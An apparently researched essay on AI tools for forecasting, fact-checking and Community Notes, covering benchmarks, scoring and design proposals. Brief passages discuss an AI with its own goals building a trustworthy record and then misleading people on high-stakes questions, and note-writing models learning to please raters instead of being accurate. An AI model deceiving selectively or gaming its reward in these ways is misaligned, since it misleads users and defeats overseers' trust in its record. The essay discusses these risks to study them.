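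A speed-up also changes which technology arrives first only if the gap between them is small. Suppose we know only that the detector will arrive between twelve months before the forgery software and twelve months after it, with every gap equally likely. A three-month speed-up reverses the order only if the detector would have been up to three months late, which has a one in eight chance. If it would have been later than that, the speed-up still shortens the dangerous period. A one in eight chance of reversing the order could easily justify the work, but nobody has estimated the real gaps for the tools the agenda favours.

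### Four ways to speed up an application

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe four ways to bring a particular application forward without making AI in general more capable.

AI learns a task better from good examples, and some kinds of example are scarce. To train an adviser that catches serious mistakes, someone could collect records of past decisions and the errors in them. Researchers could save their working notes and conversations, which show how they reach the results they publish. Good tests also help. When software can score each attempt automatically, a model can practise millions of times, which is how DeepMind's AlphaGo became so strong at the board game Go. A public test also gives developers a target, so a benchmark for AI negotiators might attract companies that had never considered building them. The best tests help developers improve the intended skill without improving many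 others.

**Scaffolding** is software built around a model to help it do a particular job. A forecasting scaffold might have the model search for news, estimate how often similar events have happened, argue against its own first answer and then give a probability. The next generation of models may do all this without help. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think building a scaffold can still be worthwhile if it helps during a critical period, or if it produces data for training later models.

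Once AI does most research, progress on a tool will depend largely on how much computing power its owners devote to it. Many models also give better answers when they can use more computing power per question. A few executives and officials could therefore greatly speed up AI mediation by reserving part of a data centre for it. Advocates will need to persuade these people beforehand, while competing demands for computing power are less intense.

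**Barriers to adoption.** Sometimes the model is good enough but nobody uses it. Developers can design a clearer interface, earn a reputation for accuracy, or add privacy protections that a cautious ministry would require. Institutions can approve purchases and train staff before the best version exists. In the table's last case, these measures would help more than another month of improvements to the detector.

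An indirect approach is sometimes better. Where a lack of data is the obstacle, a prize for a good benchmark may achieve more than collecting examples. A modest tool that works today could also attract the investment that leads to a much better one.

### Which work will last

Much of this effort could be obsolete within a couple of years. Finnveden proposes two tests for deciding what to work on.

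The first test comes from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, which is that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human knowledge. A forecasting system whose programmers wrote out each step of its reasoning would probably fail, because a larger model will learn better steps for itself. A system that automatically writes questions about future events and later checks the answers would pass, because more computing power lets it produce more questions, and each one can help to train or test a better model.

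The second test is whether other people have much stronger incentives to do the work. AI companies are already spending heavily on agents that can complete long tasks and on ways to train models on data written by other models. Both would help an AI analyst a great deal, but a small charity would add almost nothing to either effort. Finnveden suggests staying in close contact with the people doing this work, or starting epistemics projects inside the companies, to plan around their advances.

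The benefits of scaffolding often don't last. Finnveden's view of it differs from Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's mostly over how long an improvement needs to last. Finnveden is looking for improvements that last for years, while Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would accept a temporary one at the right moment. In its appendices, Forethought leans towards good datasets over scaffolding for a particular model, noting that deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete. It also favours work that needs human participants or slow biological experiments, since AI will take longer to automate it.

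Finnveden sees some value even in work that fails both tests. The people who do it gain skills they can apply to the next model, and a demonstration can persuade companies and governments to prepare. But Finnveden is unsure whether demonstrations of a specific tool would influence decision-makers much, because they may go by their general impression of how intelligent AI has become. Forecasting gives some reason for doubt, since few professions have adopted its methods even though they have worked for years. Finnveden suspects that adoption will be easier with AI, because AI developers already score their systems numerically.

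### Acting without anyone's consent

A government that wants to slow a dangerous technology usually needs the cooperation of companies and rival governments, because another investor can replace one who holds back, and a single breakthrough anywhere is enough to end the delay. Forethought argues in its appendices that these same conditions help people who want to speed up a useful tool, because they can build it themselves. It also expects them to meet less resistance, since slowing a technology means opposing everyone who hopes to gain from it.

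A team can build these tools without anyone else's agreement, but using them often requires other people's cooperation. An inspection system for arms treaties works only if rival governments allow inspections, and a forecast helps a minister only if the minister reads it. The freedom to act alone also removes a safeguard, because if nine out of ten teams decide against releasing a risky coordination tool, the tenth can still release it.

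One objection to building these tools early is that it would speed up dangerous AI. A successful tool could attract more investment to AI in general, and some tools need the same skills that people fear. 80,000 Hours itself warns that better forecasting might make AI better at planning, which could help it to disempower humans. It offers three replies: the extra hype would be tiny compared with the billions already going into AGI, people can choose safer applications such as fact-checking, and the benefits might justify some acceleration.

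The reply about scale is convincing for now, because a project with a few million dollars can be large in a field with few competitors and still negligible beside the whole AI industry. That reply would become less convincing if the field grew as much as its supporters want. Choosing safer applications works for fact-checking, but forecasting is one of the tools its supporters value most, and 80,000 Hours considers it riskier. The claim that the benefits might be worth the risks only restates the question, because it includes no estimate of either.

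In its appendices, Forethought judges that a negotiation tool is far enough from core AI research to have little effect on it, and may even slow it by drawing talented people away. Automating research in one field could help automate it in others, and Forethought would count that acceleration as a drawback. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an earlier start to the intelligence explosion might be safer. If researchers found more of the possible software improvements beforehand, fewer would remain for AI to find at top speed, and people would have longer to adapt.

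### What remains without an intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that people would lose little by doing much of the preparation, even if an intelligence explosion never comes, and compare it to home insurance. The comparison is fair for a dataset or test that people would use anyway, but less so for someone who gives up a career in pandemic prevention to build AI mediators.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, reject the idea that a superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and compress a century of progress into a few years. They launched a research organisation in November 2026 on the view that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier called AI a "normal" technology, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a category in which they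 also put electricity and the internet. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they want to measure progress towards AI that can improve itself.

Both sides agree that institutions change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to delay AI's effects, much as clinical trials delay a new drug, while MacAskill and Moorhouse fear that many effects will arrive anyway and overwhelm the institutions. Which happens probably depends on how the AI is used. A hospital needs approval and training before it can rely on an AI doctor, but a propagandist can start using a new model the day it comes out. Slow institutions would therefore delay an official fact-checking service more than the propagandists whose claims it was meant to check.

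The fear that disruption will come before the means to manage it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. Kapoor and colleagues give this fear some indirect support. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. If that gap lasts, AI will be better at producing persuasive content than at judging a difficult policy.

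Without an explosion, though, timing would matter less. A two-month gap would contain only two months of change at an ordinary pace. Courts and voters would have more time to notice and correct problems, and companies would have more time to fill gaps in the market. The claims that good reasoning helps with many problems and that people can build tools without permission would be unaffected.

Kapoor and colleagues also call resilience the most neglected part of society's defences against AI risks and want to make it central. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes a society as more resilient the better it can repeat a cycle of adaptation to AI. Tools for collective reasoning could contribute to resilience, but so could secure computer networks or spare hospital beds, so calling resilience neglected is not an endorsement of Forethought's list.

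The field may also be becoming less neglected. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". A small share of that would transform the field, in which 80,000 Hours could find only a handful of projects in 2025. But the phrase is broad, and the money could go elsewhere.

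If organisational change sets the pace, removing barriers to adoption is the most valuable of the four ways to speed up a tool. A group with enough money for one project might then do better to get an existing forecasting tool approved and used in a finance ministry than to build a slightly more accurate one.

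## Forecasting tools

A finance ministry can test a forecasting tool by comparing its forecasts with what happens, but it can't test most advice this way. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt put forecasting first in a list of epistemic tools they wrote for Forethought, because good forecasts of new technologies would give people time to prepare. In a 2026 essay for Forethought, Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden added that events provide a ground truth for forecasting that philosophy lacks. Developers can therefore keep improving a forecaster with little risk of epistemic misalignment, in which it misleads users without their noticing, and anyone can inspect its record.

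Another hope in the agendas is that a good record would earn trust. If an AI system had been right about elections, epidemics and interest rates for years, rival companies or governments might accept its forecast on a question that divides them, such as how dangerous the next generation of AI will be. AI now forecasts ordinary events about as well as the best people do, but it is much less clear that this is a reason to believe its forecasts on disputed questions.

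### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average of (p − o)² over all the questions, where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. On average, forecasters score best by stating the probability they actually believe.

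A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time, but good calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. If it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who gives a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but her Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. Another forecaster gives 90 per cent on the three rainy days and 10 per cent on the rest. She is slightly too cautious, since it always rained when she said 90 per cent, but she scores 0.01 and her forecasts are far more useful for planning.

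Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because some questions are much easier than others. A fair comparison requires either having every forecaster answer the same questions or adjusting the scores for difficulty.

### How an AI forecasting system works

The process starts with a question precise enough to have a definite answer. For example, the system might replace "Is Germany heading for a recession?" with "Will the national statistics office report two consecutive quarters of falling output by 30 June?"

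The system then searches for evidence. The one built by the start-up Cassi AI breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries for each, and discards results that are old or irrelevant. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review from the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites a system whose Brier score became 3.6 times worse when it could not search. The review also found that systems do better if they read the first results and search again, and that the choice of search company makes no consistent difference.

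Next, a language model reasons its way to a probability. Metaculus gives its own bots a standard set of instructions, which *FutureEval Spring Results* reproduces. The model has to write down how much time is left until the outcome is known, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario that would lead to each possible answer. The instructions also include a reminder that the world usually changes slowly.

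A single estimate can be badly wrong, so the system makes several and combines them. Metaculus's bots make five, and other developers use models from different companies, whose mistakes are less likely to coincide. If five runs give 12, 15, 18, 20 and 70 per cent, the average is 27 per cent but the median is 18 per cent. Taking the median therefore limits the effect of one bad run, such as one that misread an article.

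The last step corrects the system's systematic errors. If events forecast at 90 per cent have happened only 80 per cent of the time, the system should lower such forecasts. Platt scaling does this by fitting a smooth curve to past forecasts and their outcomes. It improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in Metaculus's analysis. Many developers also forbid forecasts near 0 or 100 per cent, because a single confident mistake can outweigh many small gains in score.

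The software around the model improves forecasts at little cost. According to the Metaculus review, the five best systems in late 2025 beat the same model without such software by as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this kind of temporary lead could matter at a critical moment. The most successful developers were spending about $1.40 per question.

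### Results against human forecasters

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), Halawi, Zhang and colleagues combined search, extra training and multiple estimates to achieve a Brier score of 0.179. This was better than the 0.208 of the best model without these additions, but worse than the human crowd's 0.149 on the same questions. Another early test, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), pooled several models' answers and found no significant difference from a human crowd (0.20 against 0.19), though the test was too small to rule out a large difference.

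Superforecasters, people with a record of unusual accuracy in past tournaments, are a harder standard. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI on ForecastBench, a test that asks about events that haven't happened yet. Half its questions come from public databases, such as whether a share price will rise, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In the first results, from 2024, superforecasters and the median forecast from the public both beat every model. By October 2025 the public had fallen to 22nd place, but superforecasters still led with a score of 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model (lower is better). The institute projected in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

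The institute's July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which more often concern one-off events and require judgement.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their answers. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

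Good Judgment also suspects that the models copy market prices. Forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market's price, which is itself a forecast by many people, and one earlier model's forecasts matched those prices almost perfectly. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than they would have by submitting the price they were shown. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus could not show that any entry beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each would pass the significance test if it were the only entry tested.

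ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 per cent earns 50. These models couldn't search for news, so the result understates what a complete system can do. The gap is still a concern for an intelligence explosion, when many important questions would be too new to have a market price.

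Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer some of the same questions as bots that cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus then compares the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, chosen by their results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals', so a tie scores 0.

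| Tournament | Bots' average score against the professionals | Were the professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82 per cent as much probability as the professionals did. A score of −0.26 would mean 99.7 per cent as much. The spring contest had only 99 questions, and its margin of error ran from −4.9 to +2.4, so either the bots or the professionals could really have been slightly better.

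*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the latest result and is the best evidence of how well AI forecasts, because humans and bots were forecasting at the same time. When Metaculus ranked every forecaster separately, human professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Adding more bots to a team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

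Results from other contests are similar. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he withdrew that claim, noting that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. He thinks human judgement matters less than he once believed, because it often substitutes for research that people have no time to do. One agent, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

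According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times found that an AI system predicted Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions no better than the markets did. By its own account, the system had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters had beaten the markets, and gave the September 2025 rate cut a 100 per cent chance when the markets put it in the low 90s.

### Why back-tests mislead

Developers improving an AI forecaster can't wait a year after each change to see whether it helped. They can instead run a back-test, in which they ask the system to forecast events that have already happened, using only information published beforehand. Several earlier announcements that AI had matched superforecasters relied on back-tests, which Metaculus distrusts.

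Answers easily leak into back-tests. A news site may update an old article without changing its date, a search engine may record the wrong date, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. Telling the model to ignore the outcome does not work. Even a small leak can change which of two similar scores is better. If a system with a true Brier score of 0.12 has the answers to a tenth of the questions, its back-test score will improve to 0.108. One system in the Metaculus review scored 0.108 in a back-test, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Its developers had measured leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results, so leakage need not explain its lead, but the margin is too small to tell whether it does.

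Careful back-tests can still be useful. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes an environment that shows a forecasting agent only what it could have found at the time. Scores in this environment were consistent with scores in FutureX, a weekly contest to forecast future events, where the system ranked first overall in June 2026.

A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on old data. In the 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden imagines models trained without any data from the last 3, 30 or 300 years. Researchers could ask the 30-year version about the decades after its cutoff and learn which ways of reasoning work over long periods. They could get many such models from one training run by feeding in documents in chronological order and saving copies along the way.

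Developers can't train a model on text in chronological order at short notice, because they have to choose the order before an expensive run begins, and small trials would first have to show that it doesn't make the model worse. Researchers would also have to date a huge number of documents, though dating an old page too late is harmless, since it only leaves the model with less to read. For the longest forecasting periods, there is too little old text, so modern AI would have to write more of it and might reveal later events.

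### Where the questions and answers come from

AI can produce new questions instead of reusing old ones. In Finnveden's proposal, one system writes questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others forecast the answers, and another reads the paper and scores the forecasts. ForecastBench already generates its database questions automatically from templates. Questions about politics are harder to settle. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament.

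Learning to forecast from outcomes works much better over short periods than long ones. Finnveden expects forecasters to learn next-day prediction through practice, as people learn to catch a ball, without being able to explain their methods. For events one to twelve months away, there would be fewer results, but enough to compare styles of reasoning and teach the best ones. Beyond a year, there would be almost no outcomes to learn from, so developers would have to rely on people's opinions of which forecasts sound sensible, informed by what had worked over shorter periods.

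A forecast can also change the event it predicts. For example, a bank might have a 20 per cent chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, but every 10 percentage points in a published forecast might lead enough depositors to withdraw their money to add 5 points to that chance. A forecast of 20 per cent would then raise the chance to 30 per cent. The only accurate forecast would be 40 per cent, and publishing it would double the bank's original chance of failing. A warning about an epidemic can have the opposite effect, because people may act on it and reduce the spread, which makes the warning look wrong.

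Scoring rewards accuracy, so it gives no protection against forecasts that are accurate and harmful. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden think people would have to trust AI forecasters a great deal before such forecasts became a serious problem, which leaves time to prepare. That seems right for most questions, but a few thousand nervous depositors are enough to start a bank run. One partial answer is to publish conditional forecasts, such as a bank's chance of failure with and without a government guarantee.

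### What a track record can prove

Evidence from human forecasters suggests that success on ordinary questions may not carry over to disputed ones. Between 2021 and 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of how well AI would do on standard tests, including one of competition mathematics. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI improved much faster than superforecasters or AI experts had expected. The superforecasters did worst, despite their excellent records. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had adjusted their forecasts, but the superforecasters were still underestimating progress.

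Superforecasters did better in a larger study. In 2022, 169 people forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on the 38 short-range questions settled by mid-2025. On these questions, a proven forecasting record was about as useful as knowledge of the subject. This result gives no basis for choosing between the two groups where their long-range forecasts conflict.

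Forecasts of rare disasters are especially hard to judge from a track record, and there will never be a record of human extinction to judge them by. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 independent disasters a 1 per cent chance and another gives each a 5 per cent chance. The chance that none happens is 82 per cent if the first forecaster is right and 36 per cent if the second is. If none happens, the evidence therefore favours the first by little more than two to one, although the second's estimate of the danger is five times higher.

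AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, though it accepts that companies may find forecasts of existential risk useful. A company told to stop releasing its models openly can demand an explanation, and a forecaster's good track record doesn't count as one.

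An AI system with goals of its own could forecast honestly on thousands of routine questions and mislead people on the one that mattered to it. Finnveden suggests having a team build AI forecasters designed to mislead subtly, then checking whether the people they advise notice. If people don't notice, even an excellent track record wouldn't protect them from being misled on questions the system can recognise as high-stakes.

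Drawing a more modest inference from track records holds up better than trusting whichever system has the best one. People could learn which kinds of argument have tended to predict well, and rely on those kinds for questions that nobody can yet score. Finnveden wants these lessons stated in terms people can understand, for example that arguments from analogy tend to do badly. Two officials who disagree about the danger of AI could also write down what each expects within the next year, and ask a forecaster with a good track record about those events. The forecaster's record would then be relevant to part of their disagreement, though this wouldn't settle their argument.

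### Tools for strategic awareness

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools that would make forecasting and similar analysis available to everyone. The simplest, which Forethought calls ambient superforecasting, would produce forecasts on demand. A user would type a vague question, such as how good British AI will be in two years. The tool would propose several precise versions, forecast each one, and explain how the answers might differ from what the user had in mind. It would also warn users about subjects on which its record was weak. Most of the parts already exist, but the warning is hard to build because many of the most important questions are unlike those models have learned from, and models often fail to detect this.

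Scenario planning usually takes experts and days of workshops. In Forethought's automated version, a minister would describe a situation and a possible response. AI systems would play the governments, companies and other actors involved, and another AI system, the "game master", would decide the effects of their choices. After hundreds of runs, the minister would see which outcomes were common and which decisions led to them.

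Those counts could mislead. If the game master tends to make conflicts escalate, war might occur in 60 per cent of the runs whatever its real likelihood. Nobody can check a scenario for 2030 until then, so Forethought suggests running the system on historical crises and comparing its short-range results with good forecasts. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, a 2026 method from Metaculus and the research organisation RAND, also combines scenario planning with forecasts from a crowd. An early AI tool, Squishy Computer's *Deep Future*, produces scenarios, warning signs and possible responses in about 15 minutes, which its developer says replaces several days' work. The speed helps a minister who would otherwise have no analysis, but it doesn't make the scenarios more accurate.

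The third sketch is a tool for understanding the present. It would automate open-source intelligence (OSINT), the analysis of public material such as company accounts, official statements and news reports. A newspaper reader could click on a claim and see who benefits from it and what else might explain it. If a company blamed a foreign state for a hack and its competitors blamed an employee, the tool would estimate how likely each explanation is and show its evidence. It could also use databases that score public figures on their past predictions.

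Intelligence agencies and large companies can already afford such analysis, so making it cheap could reduce their advantage over everyone else. They would still have private information, though, and would learn to publish more selectively. Forethought guesses that the tool would help anyway because there is enough unused public information, but isn't confident.

Bad actors could also use these tools. Forethought, like 80,000 Hours, favours giving many people access, but if forecasts keep improving with more computing power, the richest users will still get the best ones.

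### Whether forecasts change decisions

Decision-makers act on some forecasts and not others. In June 1944, General Eisenhower postponed the Normandy landings by a day because his meteorologists predicted a storm. In January 1986, engineers warned that cold weather could cause the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger's boosters to fail. Managers approved the launch anyway, and all seven astronauts died the next day. Eisenhower wanted to know what his forecasters told him, and he could act on it by waiting. The Challenger managers did not welcome the engineers' warning, and the engineers could not say how likely the failure was.

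There is less evidence about forecasts of politics and technology. Governments have experimented with prediction markets, early-warning systems and war games, but fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* notes that people know less about how well these work. Gooen (2025), who has spent years building tools for such analysis, says in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* that forecasting organisations have struggled to produce estimates relevant to decisions, and that leaders often ignore those that are. Gooen gives no examples but offers a plausible reason: bad decisions often come from stubbornness or conflicts of interest, and somebody has usually already recommended the right choice.

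Greater accuracy also has limited value, because it changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across the threshold for acting. If a health minister would stockpile vaccines at a 30 per cent risk of an epidemic, improving the estimate from 10 to 15 per cent would not change the minister's decision.

De Neufville blames the form in which forecasters deliver their work. A minister can't learn from a single probability why an epidemic is likely or what would prevent it, and reconvening a panel of experts for every follow-up question is too slow and expensive. An AI forecaster could answer all of those questions in an afternoon. That would help a minister who wants to know but lacks the time much more than one who, like the managers in 1986, has heard the warning and would rather not believe it. Official users also face other barriers, such as purchasing rules.

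## Fact-checking and source-tracing tools

Many public disputes are about past events, such as who fired on a crowd or where a virus came from, and no later event settles them the way a vote count settles an election forecast. Designers of fact-checking tools therefore need another way to decide what to tell readers, and readers who distrust whoever decides will ignore the tool. The biggest social networks now ask people who usually disagree with each other to decide. Other designers want to show readers where a claim came from and let them judge it for themselves.

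### How Community Notes selects a note

Community Notes lets users of the social network X write short notes that correct a post or add context, and rate notes written by others. X, then called Twitter, began testing the system with 500 people in January 2021 and made notes visible worldwide in December 2022. *The Making of Community Notes*, by Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, who built the system, reports that fact-checkers often took several days to check a claim and that many people did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading.

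In the pilot, a note passed if 84 per cent of its raters found it helpful. A rule like that favours whichever side has more raters. The builders replaced it with a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for notes that appeal to people who have disagreed about earlier notes. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core, which predicts how each person will rate each note:

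predicted rating = baseline + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The baseline reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The rater term reflects how generous a particular rater is, so praise from someone who likes nearly every note adds little to any note's score. The viewpoint terms account for people's tendency to prefer notes that agree with their own views. The note term captures the appeal that the other terms don't explain, and the system uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

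The algorithm finds the numbers that best fit everyone's past ratings, using the viewpoint terms to explain as much of the variation as possible. People who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways get viewpoints of opposite sign, without anyone labelling them left-wing or right-wing.

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the baseline is 0.40, and all raters are equally generous, so each has a rater term of zero. Left-wing raters have a viewpoint of +1 and right-wing raters −1. Two people each write a note on a post about a riot. The first note accuses the poster of spreading hatred, and 90 per cent of left-wing raters but 10 per cent of right-wing raters find it helpful. The second points out that the post's video was filmed in a different country three years earlier, and 85 per cent of left-wing raters and 75 per cent of right-wing raters find it helpful.

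| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Note term (the helpfulness score) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Viewpoint effect on left-wing raters | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| Viewpoint effect on right-wing raters | −0.40 | −0.05 |
| Predicted rating from the left | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Predicted rating from the right | 0.10 | 0.75 |

If a note needed a score of 0.30 to appear, only the bridging note would qualify. If 950 of 1,000 raters were left-wing, the partisan note would get 860 helpful ratings and the bridging note 845. Both would pass the pilot's 84 per cent rule, and the partisan note would rank higher. The formula would still give the partisan note 0.10 and the bridging note 0.40, because it attributes the partisan note's popularity on the left to viewpoint.

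This also makes the system hard to manipulate by sheer numbers. If a thousand party activists approve each other's notes, their ratings mostly show that they share a viewpoint. But a patient group could spend months rating notes the way its opponents do, then use that history to make a partisan note appear to have support from both sides.

Baxter and colleagues argue that bridging produces accurate notes, because people who disagree about most things tend to find the same note helpful only when it is accurate. This is plausible for notes that correct misdated videos or misquoted statistics, but opposing camps can share a mistake or disagree about a true statement. Baxter and colleagues' interviewer noticed that polarising notes tended to make general claims, such as that the 2020 election was decided fairly, while successful notes corrected a particular statistic or photograph.

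Coleman defends leaving out notes that are correct but divisive, because a note that readers think is biased won't inform them and may make them trust other notes less. This policy is reasonable for a social network, but it means Community Notes may add nothing to a dispute over whether an election was stolen, where a shared answer would be especially valuable.

### What the notes achieve

*Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 56 studies of the system. Early results suggested that notes can leave users better informed and reduce the spread of misleading posts. Baxter and colleagues also mention a study in which people trusted notes about a specific post more than standard misinformation labels. The wording around a note probably matters too. Coleman's first design was an orange box headed "This is misleading information". After many revisions, the heading became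 "Readers added context they thought people might want to know".

Speed and coverage limit these benefits. Most proposed notes never win agreement from both sides, and those that do can appear only after someone has written them and enough people have rated them. Suppose notes appear on 20 per cent of misleading posts, but only after 60 per cent of those posts' readers have seen the post. Then 8 per cent of all views of misleading posts would include a note. If faster writers doubled the share of posts with notes and got each note up in time for 60 per cent of readers, the figure would be 24 per cent.

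YouTube, Meta and TikTok have launched their own versions of the system anyway, and in January 2025 Meta announced that its version would replace professional fact-checking in the United States. Lloyd and colleagues say it is unclear whether notes can replace professionals. Crowds can be about as accurate as professionals in some circumstances, but their accuracy depends on who is in them. The companies say they based their versions on X's algorithm, but only X publishes its code and data, so outside researchers can't check whether the other versions work as well as X's.

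### Notes written by AI

Li and colleagues propose letting AI write notes while people do all the rating. Three of the researchers, including Coleman and Baxter, work on Community Notes at X. The group argues that people's trust in a note depends more on who approved it than on who wrote it. An AI writer would choose a post that is spreading fast or that users have flagged, search for sources, weigh conflicting evidence and draft a neutral note. The same people would rate both AI and human notes.

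By late 2025, X had opened Community Notes to AI writers built by its users, and the first bot-written notes appeared that year under the same approval process as human notes. Forethought concluded in December 2025 that bots could already write notes that people find helpful, at least about some kinds of misleading post. In a 2024 experiment, a fully automated system sometimes matched the quality of human notes in a fraction of the time.

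The share of AI-written notes that raters approve is an unreliable measure of success because it depends heavily on which posts a bot chooses. A bot that took on disputed claims about vaccines might have few notes approved and still do more good than one that only pointed out recycled photographs and had most of its notes approved. A fair test would have people and bots write notes on the same posts, without telling raters who wrote which.

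Raters' judgements could also be used to train better AI writers, a method Li and colleagues call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A second AI model would predict how people with different views would rate a draft. The system would combine those predictions into an expected note term and use it as the writer's reward. In the example above, the note about the old video would earn a reward of 0.40 and the partisan one 0.10, so the writer would learn to produce more notes like the first.

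The writer could learn to please raters without being right. Suppose people submit 1,000 notes, of which 900 are accurate, and raters approve 20 per cent of the accurate ones and 5 per cent of the others. Readers would see 180 accurate notes and 5 inaccurate ones. If AI became so persuasive that raters approved inaccurate notes as often as accurate ones, readers would see 20 inaccurate notes out of 200, or one in ten. Li and colleagues recognise this risk and expect it to grow as AI gets better at assembling what looks like solid evidence for almost any claim. They suggest using AI debate, described earlier, to help raters judge each note.

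Raters are also in short supply. If users provide 100,000 ratings a day and a note needs 50, they can settle 2,000 notes a day. If bots submitted 20,000 notes a day, each would get five ratings on average, and important notes could get lost among trivial ones. Reusing notes that people have already approved would help. A note identifying an old video could go on every copy of it, so that each human judgement counts many times. But the note could also end up on a post by a journalist who shared the video to debunk it, and Li and colleagues warn that mistaken matches could significantly undermine trust in the system.

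Human writers might also lose interest if bots got to every post first. That would be a loss, because people are good at covering breaking news and obscure subjects, and they have found uses for notes that the designers did not plan, such as warning about scams. AI-written notes could all become equally bland, because the safest way to win approval from all sides is to be inoffensive. Li and colleagues suggest rewarding writers for trying new approaches as well as for high predicted scores.

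### Notes across the whole web

Forethought's December 2025 design sketches extend this idea beyond social networks. In the first, a browser would show a note on a small card next to any questionable claim, whether in a newspaper or on a company's website. AI would write the note and link it to a longer report with sources. Another AI system would predict whether a large consensus of readers would find the note helpful, taking into account who reads that site. If so, the note could appear at once. The system would later correct its predictions using readers' actual reactions.

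This is faster than what Li and colleagues propose, but it gives up their main safeguard, because an AI system would decide what people see for the first few hours. One compromise would be to use predictions to approve only routine notes, such as those on recycled images, and to wait for human raters on everything else.

Forethought estimates that deciding whether a post needs a note and then writing it would take about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge for use. It thinks 100 is probably too few and 10,000 probably too many. With good models at the prices of the time, that came to between 1 and 10 cents per post. This would be too expensive if each reader paid separately, but split among 10,000 readers it is at most a thousandth of a cent each. Forethought therefore expects the main obstacles to be social. People may not adopt such a system, or may not trust the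 good versions more than the misleading ones.

### Highlighting misleading rhetoric

Notes usually deal with flagrant errors. Forethought's second sketch, rhetoric highlighting, is aimed at subtler problems such as insinuation, selective quotation, emotionally loaded language and citations that don't support what the author claims. It could therefore catch some of the misleading but accurate statements that sentence-by-sentence fact-checking misses. The software would work in five steps:

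1. Break the text into claims, including those it only implies.
2. Retrieve the relevant passages from any works it cites, along with other background.
3. Run AI classifiers trained to recognise different kinds of rhetorical trick.
4. Estimate how serious each possible problem is.
5. Choose which ones to show, leaving out minor, unclear or repetitive warnings.

The reader would see a faint underline or a coloured highlight, with a one-line explanation on request. Writers could run the same software on their drafts to catch ambiguous sentences before publishing.

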